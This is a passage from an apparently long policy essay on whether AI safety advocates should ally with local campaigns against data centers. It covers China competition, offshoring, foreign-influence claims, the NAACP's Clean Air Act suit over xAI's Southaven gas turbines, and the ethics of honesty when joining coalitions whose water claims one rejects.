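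A large lead may even make the race faster. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how competition between countries could escalate. When one government feels threatened by another's AI, it puts more electricity, water and skilled workers into its own, and its rival may do the same or try to damage those resources. The paper gives Iran's targeting of data centers with drones as an example. Its model is a diagram of causes that Clancy and Naugle consider plausible but haven't tested against data. The model doesn't show whether China would ease off if American construction slowed or see a chance to catch up.

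In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the most advanced systems. The objection that fewer American data centers would help China in the AI race would be much weaker if both countries agreed to slow down.

The talks also give advocates a reason to be careful about a moratorium that binds only the United States. An American negotiator could offer to limit construction in exchange for Chinese limits, but only if Congress hadn't already stopped construction. Supporters of the Sanders bill could reply that China has little reason to believe such an offer until Americans show they are willing to stop.

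### Data centers that move abroad

Companies could also build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, as they did around Singapore. Purser worries that the United States would then lose the influence it gets from hosting data centers on its own territory. She points out that Saudi Arabia recently set aside $40 billion for AI investments.

However, American law can also apply to American companies abroad. Governments usually claim authority over what happens on their territory, but they can also claim it over their own citizens and companies in other countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this authority would reach. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and looked up who operated each one.

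| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies or governments of the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| No operator found | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run only a few of the projects, but these are the most expensive, so Washington could claim some authority over about half of the investment. It could require those companies to keep records, check how customers use the computers, or cut off some customers. If Microsoft responded to a local ban by building in Malaysia, the federal government would keep some control over the data center, but the state could no longer require safety audits as a condition of a permit.

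The estimate is rough because Richardson and colleagues found no operator for more than a third of the value, and they think they undercounted Chinese projects, which are hard to find in public records. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current AI boom. They warn that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host government allows. A host government could, for example, refuse to let American inspectors in.

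Moving projects abroad might also help Chinese developers directly. Current export controls generally let Chinese customers rent computing power in data centers outside China, according to Epoch AI, so a new campus in Southeast Asia could serve them. Some chips sent abroad may also be smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

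In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI. Companies may hesitate to put their most valuable chips within range of Iranian drones. The Sanders bill's export ban would also prevent most moves of this kind.

### Claims that China is behind the opposition

Some people in the industry go further and say China is stirring up the campaigns. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of it, according to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Utah's Stratos project, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that its opponents were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, as Richards (2026)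 reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

Axios reports that two Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", repeatedly attack American data centers. The Indiana page has 44,000 followers. The industry groups that collected these examples admit they can't say how many such posts come from China or its allies. Some of the posts they flagged drew on real American news stories.

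The clearest evidence of a Chinese operation comes from OpenAI. In June it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Chinese, asking for comments about rising electricity bills that would look as if Americans had written them. OpenAI thinks a private company ran the accounts for provincial government clients in China.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no sign that the operation's posts had spread much beyond its own accounts. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it wants to build data centers. That makes its conclusion more believable, since a finding that China had misled the public would have suited OpenAI better.

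The evidence in two other reports is weaker than their headlines suggest. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, analyzed Russian, Chinese and Iranian posts about data centers, and the New York Times covered the analysis in July. Richards checked the examples and found that nearly all of them translated or reposted work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told him that it didn't try to measure the posts' impact.

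*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that in August the social media platform X identified about 200,000 accounts as part of a suspected Chinese bot farm. According to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?*, only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy in ways that X thought could manipulate the debate.

Independent researchers have found little more. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told Michigan Public, "We haven't found much." *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that the analytics company Graphika followed the opposition across several platforms for a year and, with two exceptions, saw no organized or large-scale foreign campaign. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta says China is exploiting Americans' existing worries about electricity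 and water.

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Andy Masley (2026) calls the evidence of Chinese influence on opposition to data centers weak, though he has more reason than most to welcome that explanation, since he thinks much of the opposition rests on false claims. The most substantial case he found is a billionaire, aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, who funds fringe left-wing groups in the United States. Some of those groups have recently started campaigning against data centers and, alongside many angry residents, helped block them in one or two places.

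## What does the dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis show?

Residents and civil rights groups around Memphis, Tennessee, have spent about two years fighting the gas turbines that power data centers run by Elon Musk's xAI. They have won important court rulings and forced the removal of some turbines, but xAI has kept expanding, and there is no sign that its model training has slowed. Of all the local fights, this one should have suited AI safety advocates best, because xAI trains frontier models at the site and the main complaint doesn't rest on doubtful claims about water.

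### From Boxtown to Southaven

xAI built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 2024. The company says it took four months, a sixth of the time people had estimated, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*. The site is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a median income of $37,000 (Unicorn Riot's *Data Centers, the Climate Crisis, and Community Defense*).

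xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1. The NAACP, the oldest and largest civil rights organization in the country, said they had no permits, and people in Boxtown fought the company over the pollution in 2025. xAI then removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15 from the Shelby County Health Department. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* gives these numbers.

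By the end of that summer xAI was installing turbines again, less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. They supply Colossus 2, a much larger data center about a mile north, on the Tennessee side of the state line. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) explains that xAI used turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it. Building in Mississippi also put the turbines under a different regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, which told xAI in July 2025 that they would need no air permit.

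The plant grew quickly. It started with 18 turbines, according to Katherine Lin of Mississippi Today. The NAACP counted 27 by December 2025, and its lawyers counted 59 in June 2026. In July state regulators found 69, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. By then the plant could produce about 1,775 MW, as much as the largest power plants in Mississippi. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI early in 2026 and now runs the sites.

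### Are turbines on trailers mobile?

The turbines in Southaven went through none of the steps that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires before a company builds a major source of pollution. The company must get a permit, show through computer modeling that the plant won't push air pollution past federal limits, install the best available pollution controls, and give the public a chance to comment. A plant like this one counts as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year.

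xAI's defense is that each turbine sits on a flatbed trailer, which makes it a mobile machine and not a power plant. Mississippi's regulators agreed and let the company run the turbines for up to a year without permits. The NAACP points to the federal definition, under which a turbine is stationary unless it moves under its own power, or is meant to, while it works. A company may put a stationary turbine on a vehicle to make it portable, and it is still stationary.

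EPA appears to have agreed with the NAACP early in 2026, when it ruled that turbines like those in Southaven need permits. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines running nearly two weeks after the ruling. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. Simon (2026), the journalist who shot the footage, published it in February in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*.

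### What the plant emits

The NAACP's lawyers base their emissions estimates on the type and number of turbines. In the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), they put emissions from the first 27 at over 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. That is nearly seven times the threshold for a permit, and the lawyers think it probably makes the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in the Memphis area. They have since published higher figures, which probably cover the larger fleet.

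| | 27 turbines, end of 2025 | Larger fleet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | at least 495 MW | about 1,775 MW in July |
| Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | 1,700 | more than 5,000 |
| Fine particles, tons a year | 180 | more than 400 |
| Formaldehyde, tons a year | 19 | more than 47 |
| Carbon monoxide, tons a year | 500 or 580 | not given |

The two columns are roughly consistent, since capacity rose about 3.6-fold and the nitrogen oxides estimate about threefold. The two carbon monoxide figures come from Earthjustice's summary of the case and from The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), which describes the court's summary of the complaint.

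These figures are all potential emissions, roughly the most the plant could release in a year, and they come from one side of a lawsuit. They don't measure how much pollution people in Southaven breathe, which depends on how hard the turbines run, the wind and other sources nearby. The county officially meets federal air standards. Readings from monitors near the homes, before and after the turbines arrived, would be much better evidence of harm to health. The permit claim doesn't require such readings, because the law is based on what a plant could emit.

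The noise is easier to establish. Homes stand half a mile from the plant. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children up at night. There is a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney still compares the noise to a plane that takes off and never leaves. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think the family could afford to move. A nurse who belongs to the NAACP and rents a home less than a mile away has had to wear earplugs to sleep.

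### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI on April 14, 2026, after warning in February that it would. It asked the court to stop the turbines until the company had permits, to require the best pollution controls and to impose fines. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case went on. xAI had added more turbines since the suit began, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026).

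In June the federal government sided with xAI, asking in the Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. It accused the NAACP of "seeking to shut off the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation" that the military uses, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also asked the court to step in. In July the head of EPA, Lee Zeldin, backed the government's motion, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. He could do so without abandoning EPA's view of the turbines, because the government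 mainly argued that it can end a citizens' suit whenever it likes.

Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on October 19. On October 30 she denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines weren't mobile sources, that the NAACP could sue, and that the Constitution allows Congress to let citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe if it did.

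These rulings matter to campaigners elsewhere because a citizens' suit is one of the few legal tools that work when every responsible official sides with the company. The government asked for permission to appeal on November 30 (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If it won on appeal, it could use the same power to end suits over other data centers.

The rulings have changed little in Southaven so far. Mississippi's regulators replied that they weren't a party to the case and the order didn't bind them, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. By November the court still hadn't ruled on the injunction.

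### What an alliance would have looked like

AI safety advocates would have had good reasons to get involved. xAI trains Grok at Colossus 2, and Anthropic rents Colossus 1 to train Claude, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). An advocate who thinks most complaints about data centers and water are wrong could still honestly say that a company should get a permit before running a large gas plant beside people's homes. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing.

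Unlike at Saline Township, the same company also runs the power plant, owns the chips and trains the model.

It is unclear whether any AI safety group took part. The plaintiffs are the NAACP and its Mississippi branch, and both law groups work on environmental issues. Tipton, the president of the NAACP's county branch, organized in Southaven after learning about the health risks (Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*). The AI Now Institute cites the Boxtown turbines in its guide for opponents of data centers, but it focuses mostly on the power of AI companies and the harm they do now.

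An AI safety group probably couldn't have brought the suit alone. Organizations that sue under the Clean Air Act generally need members whom the pollution harms, and the NAACP devotes pages of its complaint to members who live near the plant and have changed their daily lives because of it. Advocates from elsewhere could have offered money, publicity or expert witnesses. For example, someone who understood frontier models could have questioned the Pentagon's account of how much the military needs Grok.

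But help from AI safety advocates could also have hurt the case. Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental work, said the suit had "always been about holding polluters accountable". The Justice Department wanted the judge to see it as an attack on American AI. A partner that openly wanted Colossus 2 to stop training models would have given the government's lawyers evidence for that view, which they lacked. An advocate who kept quiet about that aim might have been more useful in court, but then nobody would have learned anything about AI risk from the campaign.

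Safety advocates and the NAACP would also have wanted different things from a victory. If the NAACP won everything it asked for, xAI would have to run cleaner turbines with permits, but it could still train the same models on the same chips. No judge would order safety tests for Grok as a remedy for a missing air permit. The company could agree to such tests in a settlement, but to get them the NAACP would have to use bargaining power that could otherwise go toward cleaner air for its members.

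### What the campaign won

The clearest gain is at Colossus 1, where xAI went from 35 turbines to 15. The value of that reduction depends on whether one counts the turbines in Southaven, because Boxtown has fewer turbines than before but the Memphis area as a whole has far more.

SpaceX has promised to remove the 69 temporary turbines in Southaven by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). It will replace them with a permanent 1.2 GW plant of 41 turbines, which should be cleaner because a permit for a plant that size requires pollution controls. The NAACP's lawsuit may have persuaded the company to set a date, but the company was already planning to build the permanent plant, which state regulators had approved in March, a month before the NAACP sued. Opponents also appealed that permit, and the state's permit board upheld it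 after a hearing in November (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

Fines are unlikely to deter a company in this position. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, xAI could owe up to about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 MW those turbines supplied would bring in $14 million to $16 million a day. xAI may earn less while it uses the site for training, but it would still have a strong reason to run the turbines and pay any fines later.

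Mississippi's own penalties are smaller still. Regulators found in July that the company had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven, partly for a $20 billion data center, without the permits meant to keep construction runoff out of streams. SpaceX told investors the fines could reach $6.1 million, or about 0.03% of the data center's cost.

The campaign has not delayed the site either. Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026, and by the start of December it was connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. TVA said the project would help the United States "lead in Super Intelligence", which is what many AI safety advocates fear. SpaceX plans to expand the campus to 1.7 GW, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX may now be the fastest data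 center builder in the world. SpaceX hopes to build about 13 GW in 2027, and sites for more than 9 GW of it have already been identified (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026, in *Elon Is Doing It Again*).

The outcome could have been different if the court had granted the injunction in May or June, when Colossus 2 relied on the Southaven turbines. xAI would have lost much of the power for its largest training site, and replacements would have been hard to find, since buyers of some large gas turbines now wait more than five years. The effect on the industry would have been much smaller. Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of the capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks, and at the growth rate used earlier, companies add that much in about a month.

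That opportunity has mostly passed. Musk says the grid connection will supply almost a gigawatt, though TVA hasn't confirmed the figure. If he is right, SpaceX could shut down the temporary turbines and keep most of Colossus 2 running. The NAACP needed more than six months just to establish that its case could go ahead, longer than the four months the company took to build its first data center.

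### What is unusual about Memphis

Few other campaigns will have a legal claim this strong. Most developers seek permits before they turn anything on, so residents have to persuade a county board or state agency to deny them. In Southaven, the NAACP could sue in federal court over turbines that lacked permits. A campaign against a data center that runs on grid power would have no such case.

The Memphis site also had many neighbors ready to fight it, unlike the more remote frontier campuses. The NAACP has more than 2,500 members in Shelby County alone, and Boxtown residents had already fought xAI before the company moved to Southaven. Musk's fame probably helped too, since it drew national reporters to a dispute over air permits.

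SpaceX's next project may give its opponents fewer grounds for objection. It wants to build Colossus 3, a $50 billion campus, in Cochise County, Arizona, and the county's planning commission is due to vote on December 9. The company has said it won't build a gas plant there, and it plans to cool the computers with air and pump no groundwater for industrial use. But KJZZ reports that the campus would depend on gas turbines until the local utility could supply enough power. Both could be true if the turbines were temporary, as the company said the ones in Southaven were.

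At a public meeting in November, some residents booed SpaceX's staff, while others liked the promise of tax revenue and lower bills. At 6 GW, Colossus 3 would be about five times the size of Colossus 2, so an AI safety advocate would have more reason to oppose it than to oppose anything in Memphis. But local residents will have less reason to oppose it if SpaceX keeps its promises on gas and water.

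## Is it honest to join a campaign whose arguments one rejects?

An AI safety advocate could have supported the NAACP's lawsuit in Memphis without saying anything she disbelieved, because it was about missing air permits. Most campaigns against data centers would be more awkward for her. She can still join one honestly if she makes no claim she thinks is false and tells her allies her real goal, though doing either could reduce support for the campaign.

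Suppose that Ruth, who fears that advanced AI will cause human extinction, lives in an American township of 8,000 people where a developer wants to build a data center. Her neighbors ask her to speak at the public hearing and to sign a petition for a ban. One paragraph of the petition blames AI for using up the country's water, a common complaint that she thinks is wrong.

Water would certainly come up at the hearing. In September 2025, over a hundred people spoke against a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which is about the same size, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, according to Understanding AI. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. So Ruth has a reason to go along with the water argument, since it works.

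The table lists five things she might do, which are not equally bad.

| Act | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|
| Stating a false claim | Tell the township's officials that AI is using up the country's water |
| Repeating a misleading claim | Tell them that a typical large data center consumes 32 million gallons a year, and compare it with nothing |
| Staying silent | Talk only about noise while her neighbors blame AI for water shortages |
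| Signing a joint text for her own reasons | Sign the petition because she wants AI companies to have less compute |
| Hiding her main aim | Tell the organizers that she only wants to protect the farmland |

### Why Ruth doubts the water claim

In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, Masley calculates that American data centers consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, including the water that evaporated at the power plants supplying them. That was about 0.2% of national consumption, and AI accounted for only a fraction of the data centers' total. On site, data centers consumed about 50 million gallons a day, or 0.04% of national consumption. In the desert county around Phoenix, he estimates that they account for 0.12% of water use, compared with 3.8% for golf courses.

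However, national totals don't show what would happen in Ruth's township. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collects figures for 65 data centers around the world, mostly large ones. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as an average large office building. Data centers also need far more water in hot weather. Their water use on a peak day can be 3 to 30 times their daily average, while a hospital's is usually less than 3 times its average.

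Ruth's township might use about 660,000 gallons of water a day, judging by Masley's figures, which imply that his hometown of 16,000 people uses about 1.3 million. The median data center would add 18% to the township's use on an average day. If its peak was ten times its average, it would need 1.2 million gallons on the hottest day of the year, nearly twice what the township normally uses, and somebody would have to pay for the extra pipes and pumps. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that without large savings, American data centers could need new water capacity worth $15 billion to $58 billion by 2030, with the impact falling heavily on the communities that host them.

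Ruth is therefore right about the country as a whole but could be wrong about her township. Masley accepts that a data center can strain a local water system, though he has found only one place, Newton County, Georgia, where data centers seem to have helped push up water costs. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, told WIRED (2025) that people tend to exaggerate the problem but that "each situation has to be evaluated" based on the design of the proposed site. An air-cooled data center might need very little water. Ruth may struggle to find out which kind is proposed, because companies often make local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to keep a Google data center's water use secret.

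### False and misleading claims

If Ruth told the officials that AI was using up the country's water, she would be lying, because she would be trying to convince them of something she thinks is false. A neighbor who made the same claim and believed it would be mistaken but not lying.

Such mistakes are easy to make. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), written for members of Congress, puts data centers' direct use at about 2% of the water the country consumes. It also estimates that they used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, which is 0.04% of Masley's national total. The 2% therefore looks dozens of times too high, but a neighbor could quote it in good faith. The journalist Karen Hao confused two units in her book *Empire of AI* and overstated the water needs of a proposed Google data center in Chile by a factor of about 1,000. When Masley told her, she thanked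 him publicly and said she would correct the book.

Ruth could also mislead the officials with a true number. Cooley and Shimabuku's median data center consumes 32 million gallons of water a year, which sounds enormous, but the whole country consumes that much about every 20 seconds. That comparison could mislead the officials too, since their wells don't draw on the whole country's water. Industry groups also choose convenient comparisons. Some say most data centers use no more water than a large office building, but 91% of the sites Cooley and Shimabuku studied used more.

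The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that if a speaker sets out to deceive, choosing literally true words doesn't make the act any better. Many people instead think misleading someone is less bad than lying, partly because the listener could have asked another question. But at a hearing, where each speaker gets a few minutes, the officials would have little chance to ask Ruth for the context she left out.

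### Masley's case for telling the truth

Masley thinks AI safety advocates have special reasons to avoid both kinds of deception. They ask the public to believe the startling claim that machines may soon outthink people and could take control from them. Listeners can't easily check it, and they know that people sometimes use extreme beliefs to excuse breaking ordinary rules. Someone who thinks everyone might die has an obvious motive to lie about smaller things. But listeners can check what she says about water, and if she is careless with that, they have good reason to ignore her about extinction and to suspect that no counterargument would change her mind.

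Masley also worries that dishonesty damages public debate. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears that scientists have discovered the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons are possible. That person can't know exactly how the danger will unfold, so they need others to find mistakes in their thinking. If they win supporters with emotional tricks, others will feel free to do the same, and the debate will split into hostile camps that can't adjust when the weapons arrive. Masley thinks advanced AI is at least as uncertain, so AI safety advocates have more to lose than most if people can't correct each other's mistakes.

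Masley also argues that bad statistics attract people who don't mind them, and he thinks having many such people would harm a movement that has to make hard judgments under uncertainty. They would make it harder for the public to distinguish AI safety from a general dislike of chatbots. He began worrying about AI in 2016 and was dismayed when a panelist asked whether effective altruists were just joining the bandwagon.

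Finally, he thinks advocates owe the campaigners honesty. He wants to treat data center opponents as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question, and he thinks respecting people usually means telling them what one believes. He doesn't want to shun people who believe the water claims, since anyone can pick up a false idea.

Masley says that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group is spreading the false claims, and that most of the groups he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the claims if asked. He also says that no senior figure in AI safety has told him to keep quiet. This is good evidence about the people he knows, but he knows effective altruists better than, for example, the conservatives who run Humans First.

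The argument about reputation is hard to verify. A commenter on Masley's post admired his honesty but doubted that the public rewards it, because critics invent accusations against effective altruists anyway. The argument about recruitment doesn't depend on the public rewarding honesty, so it would still apply to Ruth even if nobody outside her township ever heard her speak.

Even if Masley is right on every point, he has mainly shown that Ruth shouldn't spread the water claim. She could follow his advice and still campaign for the ban.

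### Staying silent while allies are wrong

Ruth could talk about noise and secret contracts and let her neighbors talk about water. Staying silent isn't lying, and nobody has to correct every mistake they hear at a public meeting. But people can reasonably take someone's silence as agreement if they expect that person to know the subject. If the organizers introduced Ruth as an expert on AI, she would have more reason to speak up after a neighbor blamed AI for a national water shortage. If an official asked her directly whether that was true, she would have to give her real opinion.

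Philosophers who write about complicity would also ask whether Ruth shares the blame for what her allies say. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they knowingly take part in together, even if their own contribution made no difference. He gives the example of the bombing of Dresden, where no single airman determined the result. On this view, Ruth can't excuse herself by saying that her neighbors would have made the water claim without her.

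How much blame Ruth shares is a separate question. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin weigh, among other things, how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Most of Ruth's neighbors believe what they are saying, so the wrong is small, and she doesn't want anyone to be misled. The wrong would be larger if the organizers used the claim knowing it was false. Masley suspects some groups outside AI safety of doing this because data centers make useful political enemies.

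### Signing for different reasons

Members of a coalition usually agree on a demand but seldom on their reasons for it, as when Bannon and Sanders endorsed the same declaration on AI policy.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Sunstein sees this as a source of stability and a way for people with deep differences to show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea beyond the courts to democratic discussion.

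By Sunstein's account, Ruth could sign a petition that only asked for a ban, since she and her neighbors would agree that the township shouldn't have the data center, and she wouldn't need to explain her concerns about superintelligence. But the petition's paragraph about water is a factual claim, at the practical level where Sunstein expects people to agree, rather than a deep principle that allies can leave aside. If Ruth signed the petition as written, she would be endorsing a claim she thinks is false.

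She could ask the organizers to replace the paragraph with a demand that the developer publish how much water it would use on the hottest days. The choice is harder when the disputed claim is only a few words long. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups wrote to Congress that AI and data centers threatened Americans' "economic, environmental, climate and water security". Someone who agreed with most of that list would have had to decide whether the water claim was reason enough not to sign.

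The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and moral philosophies all accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasts this with a "mere modus vivendi", an arrangement that rests on people's interests and lasts only while circumstances suit them.

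Rawls was writing about whole societies, but a coalition of people worried about wells, power bills and human extinction looks much more like a modus vivendi. That doesn't make it dishonest, since each side in a truce can know why the other wants one. It does mean Ruth shouldn't expect the coalition to last. Experts told Spotlight PA (2026) that the political alliance against data centers may not hold.

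Rawls also expected more openness from people with power than from private citizens. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he wrote that judges, legislators, officials and candidates should explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of a conception of justice they actually hold. He exempted ordinary discussion outside government, which would include a neighborhood petition. If Ruth won local office and voted for the ban because she feared extinction, but talked only about water, she would fall well short of his ideal. Sanders did better by putting the warnings about extinction in his bill.

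### What the neighbors may really mean

Ruth's neighbors may also have a better argument than their statistics suggest. According to WIRED, a single burger takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce, and people who happily eat burgers are angry about AI's water use because they don't think AI is worth the water. Masley's percentages can't refute that judgment, because it is about what the water is for. A township could reasonably prefer to keep its spare water for farms or new homes.

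Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes data centers as a "stand-in" for larger worries about AI, jobs and inequality. ITIF (2026), which wants more data centers, calls water "a convenient hook" for general opposition because it lets opponents use regulatory procedures that can cause delays or bans. Axios also reports that an April Pew Research Center poll found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views of them. That fits the stand-in idea, but it could also mean that people everywhere have read the same alarming stories.

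If Axios and ITIF are right, many of the neighbors, like Ruth, would be signing a water petition for other reasons, and correcting their figures wouldn't change their minds. Masley thinks most opponents mean what they say. If he is right, some might drop their opposition once they learned how little water AI uses, and Ruth's silence would be harder to defend because she would be benefiting from a mistake she could have corrected.

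### Are the advocates using the residents?

Ruth might also be tempted to hide why she wants the ban, since some of her neighbors might be less willing to work with her if they knew. Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Ruth wouldn't be hiding anything if she began with a subject other than extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The post attributes the drop to people feeling powerless when they hear a story in which everybody dies. It still maintains that the risk is real, and it credits ControlAI's three-person team with using extinction risk to win over more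 than a hundred members of Parliament. Ruth can therefore talk to a neighbor about noise, as long as she tells the truth when asked why she cares. She would be lying to an ally if she said she only wanted to protect the farmland.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends organizing people around everyday harms from AI, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, because that would create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks more generally. This could benefit everyone involved, since one law might address both the everyday harms and the wider risks. But a resident could fairly feel used if an organizer asked for help with one problem mainly to gain support on another and never said so.

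The philosopher Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means allows Ruth to benefit from her neighbors' help. They want things from her too, including her signature and perhaps her knowledge of the industry. But they can agree to the exchange only if they know what she wants.

This would matter most when their interests differed. Suppose the developer offered to use treated wastewater, pay for new pipes and give money to the school. Most of the neighbors might want to accept, while Ruth would still want to refuse because the building would add compute for AI. If they knew her reasons, they could allow for them when she urged everyone to hold out, but otherwise they would wrongly assume she wanted the same thing they did. Local organizers may know little about their national partners, as Renee Spaziani found in Kenilworth when a journalist told her about Amy Kremer's past.

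The ban could also cost the neighbors money. Masley thinks residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually allow a data center. He estimates that data centers in the county around Phoenix bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon of water as golf courses do. If Ruth agrees with him about her own township, a bigger problem than the petition's wording is that she would be encouraging her neighbors to give up tax revenue for a very short delay in frontier AI. Even all the current moratoriums together would probably delay it by only days. She could still ask her neighbors to give up the revenue, but she would have to tell them that they would be making a sacrifice.

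Some data center opponents might agree to work with people whose main concern is extinction. Alex McCoy told Transformer that people who talk about everyday problems may still believe in "Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Pollsters do not appear to have asked opponents whether they would mind.

### Rules of conduct

Masley gives the most explicit rules. He says advocates shouldn't recruit people with statistics they know are wrong, but should stay friendly with people who believe those statistics and state their own views clearly. He also wants advocates to push back on false claims in public, so that nobody confuses the advocates with the wider backlash.

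People who favor joining have written less about honesty than about which concerns to start from. An advocate can follow Sherman and McCoy's advice to start from people's existing worries and still keep most of Masley's rules, provided she explains the danger of AI before asking for a favor. But a member of a coalition could hardly criticize its petition in public and expect the other members to keep working with her.

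Environmental groups have a rule that communities should decide for themselves whether to accept a project. A white paper on water, summarized by Maven's Notebook (2026), recommends that national organizations give communities the technical help they need to assess a project and then oppose it or negotiate enforceable benefits. If Ruth followed this rule, she would help her neighbors get the developer's figures and then accept their decision, even if they took the deal.

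Both sides could also campaign for more disclosure. WIRED calls for companies to publish more about their environmental effects and for critics to check their own numbers. Cooley and Shimabuku recommend that data centers report monthly water use, peak daily use and cooling technology. Ruth and her neighbors could demand those figures together without first agreeing on what the data would show.

The two sides' rules conflict if the organizers keep the water paragraph. Masley would want Ruth to say openly that it is wrong, while her allies would probably expect her to object in private and then either sign or stay out. She could avoid much of the trouble by telling the organizers before the hearing what she thinks about water and why she wants the ban. They might still want her to speak, or prefer someone else.

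## Would an alliance make AI safety a partisan climate issue?

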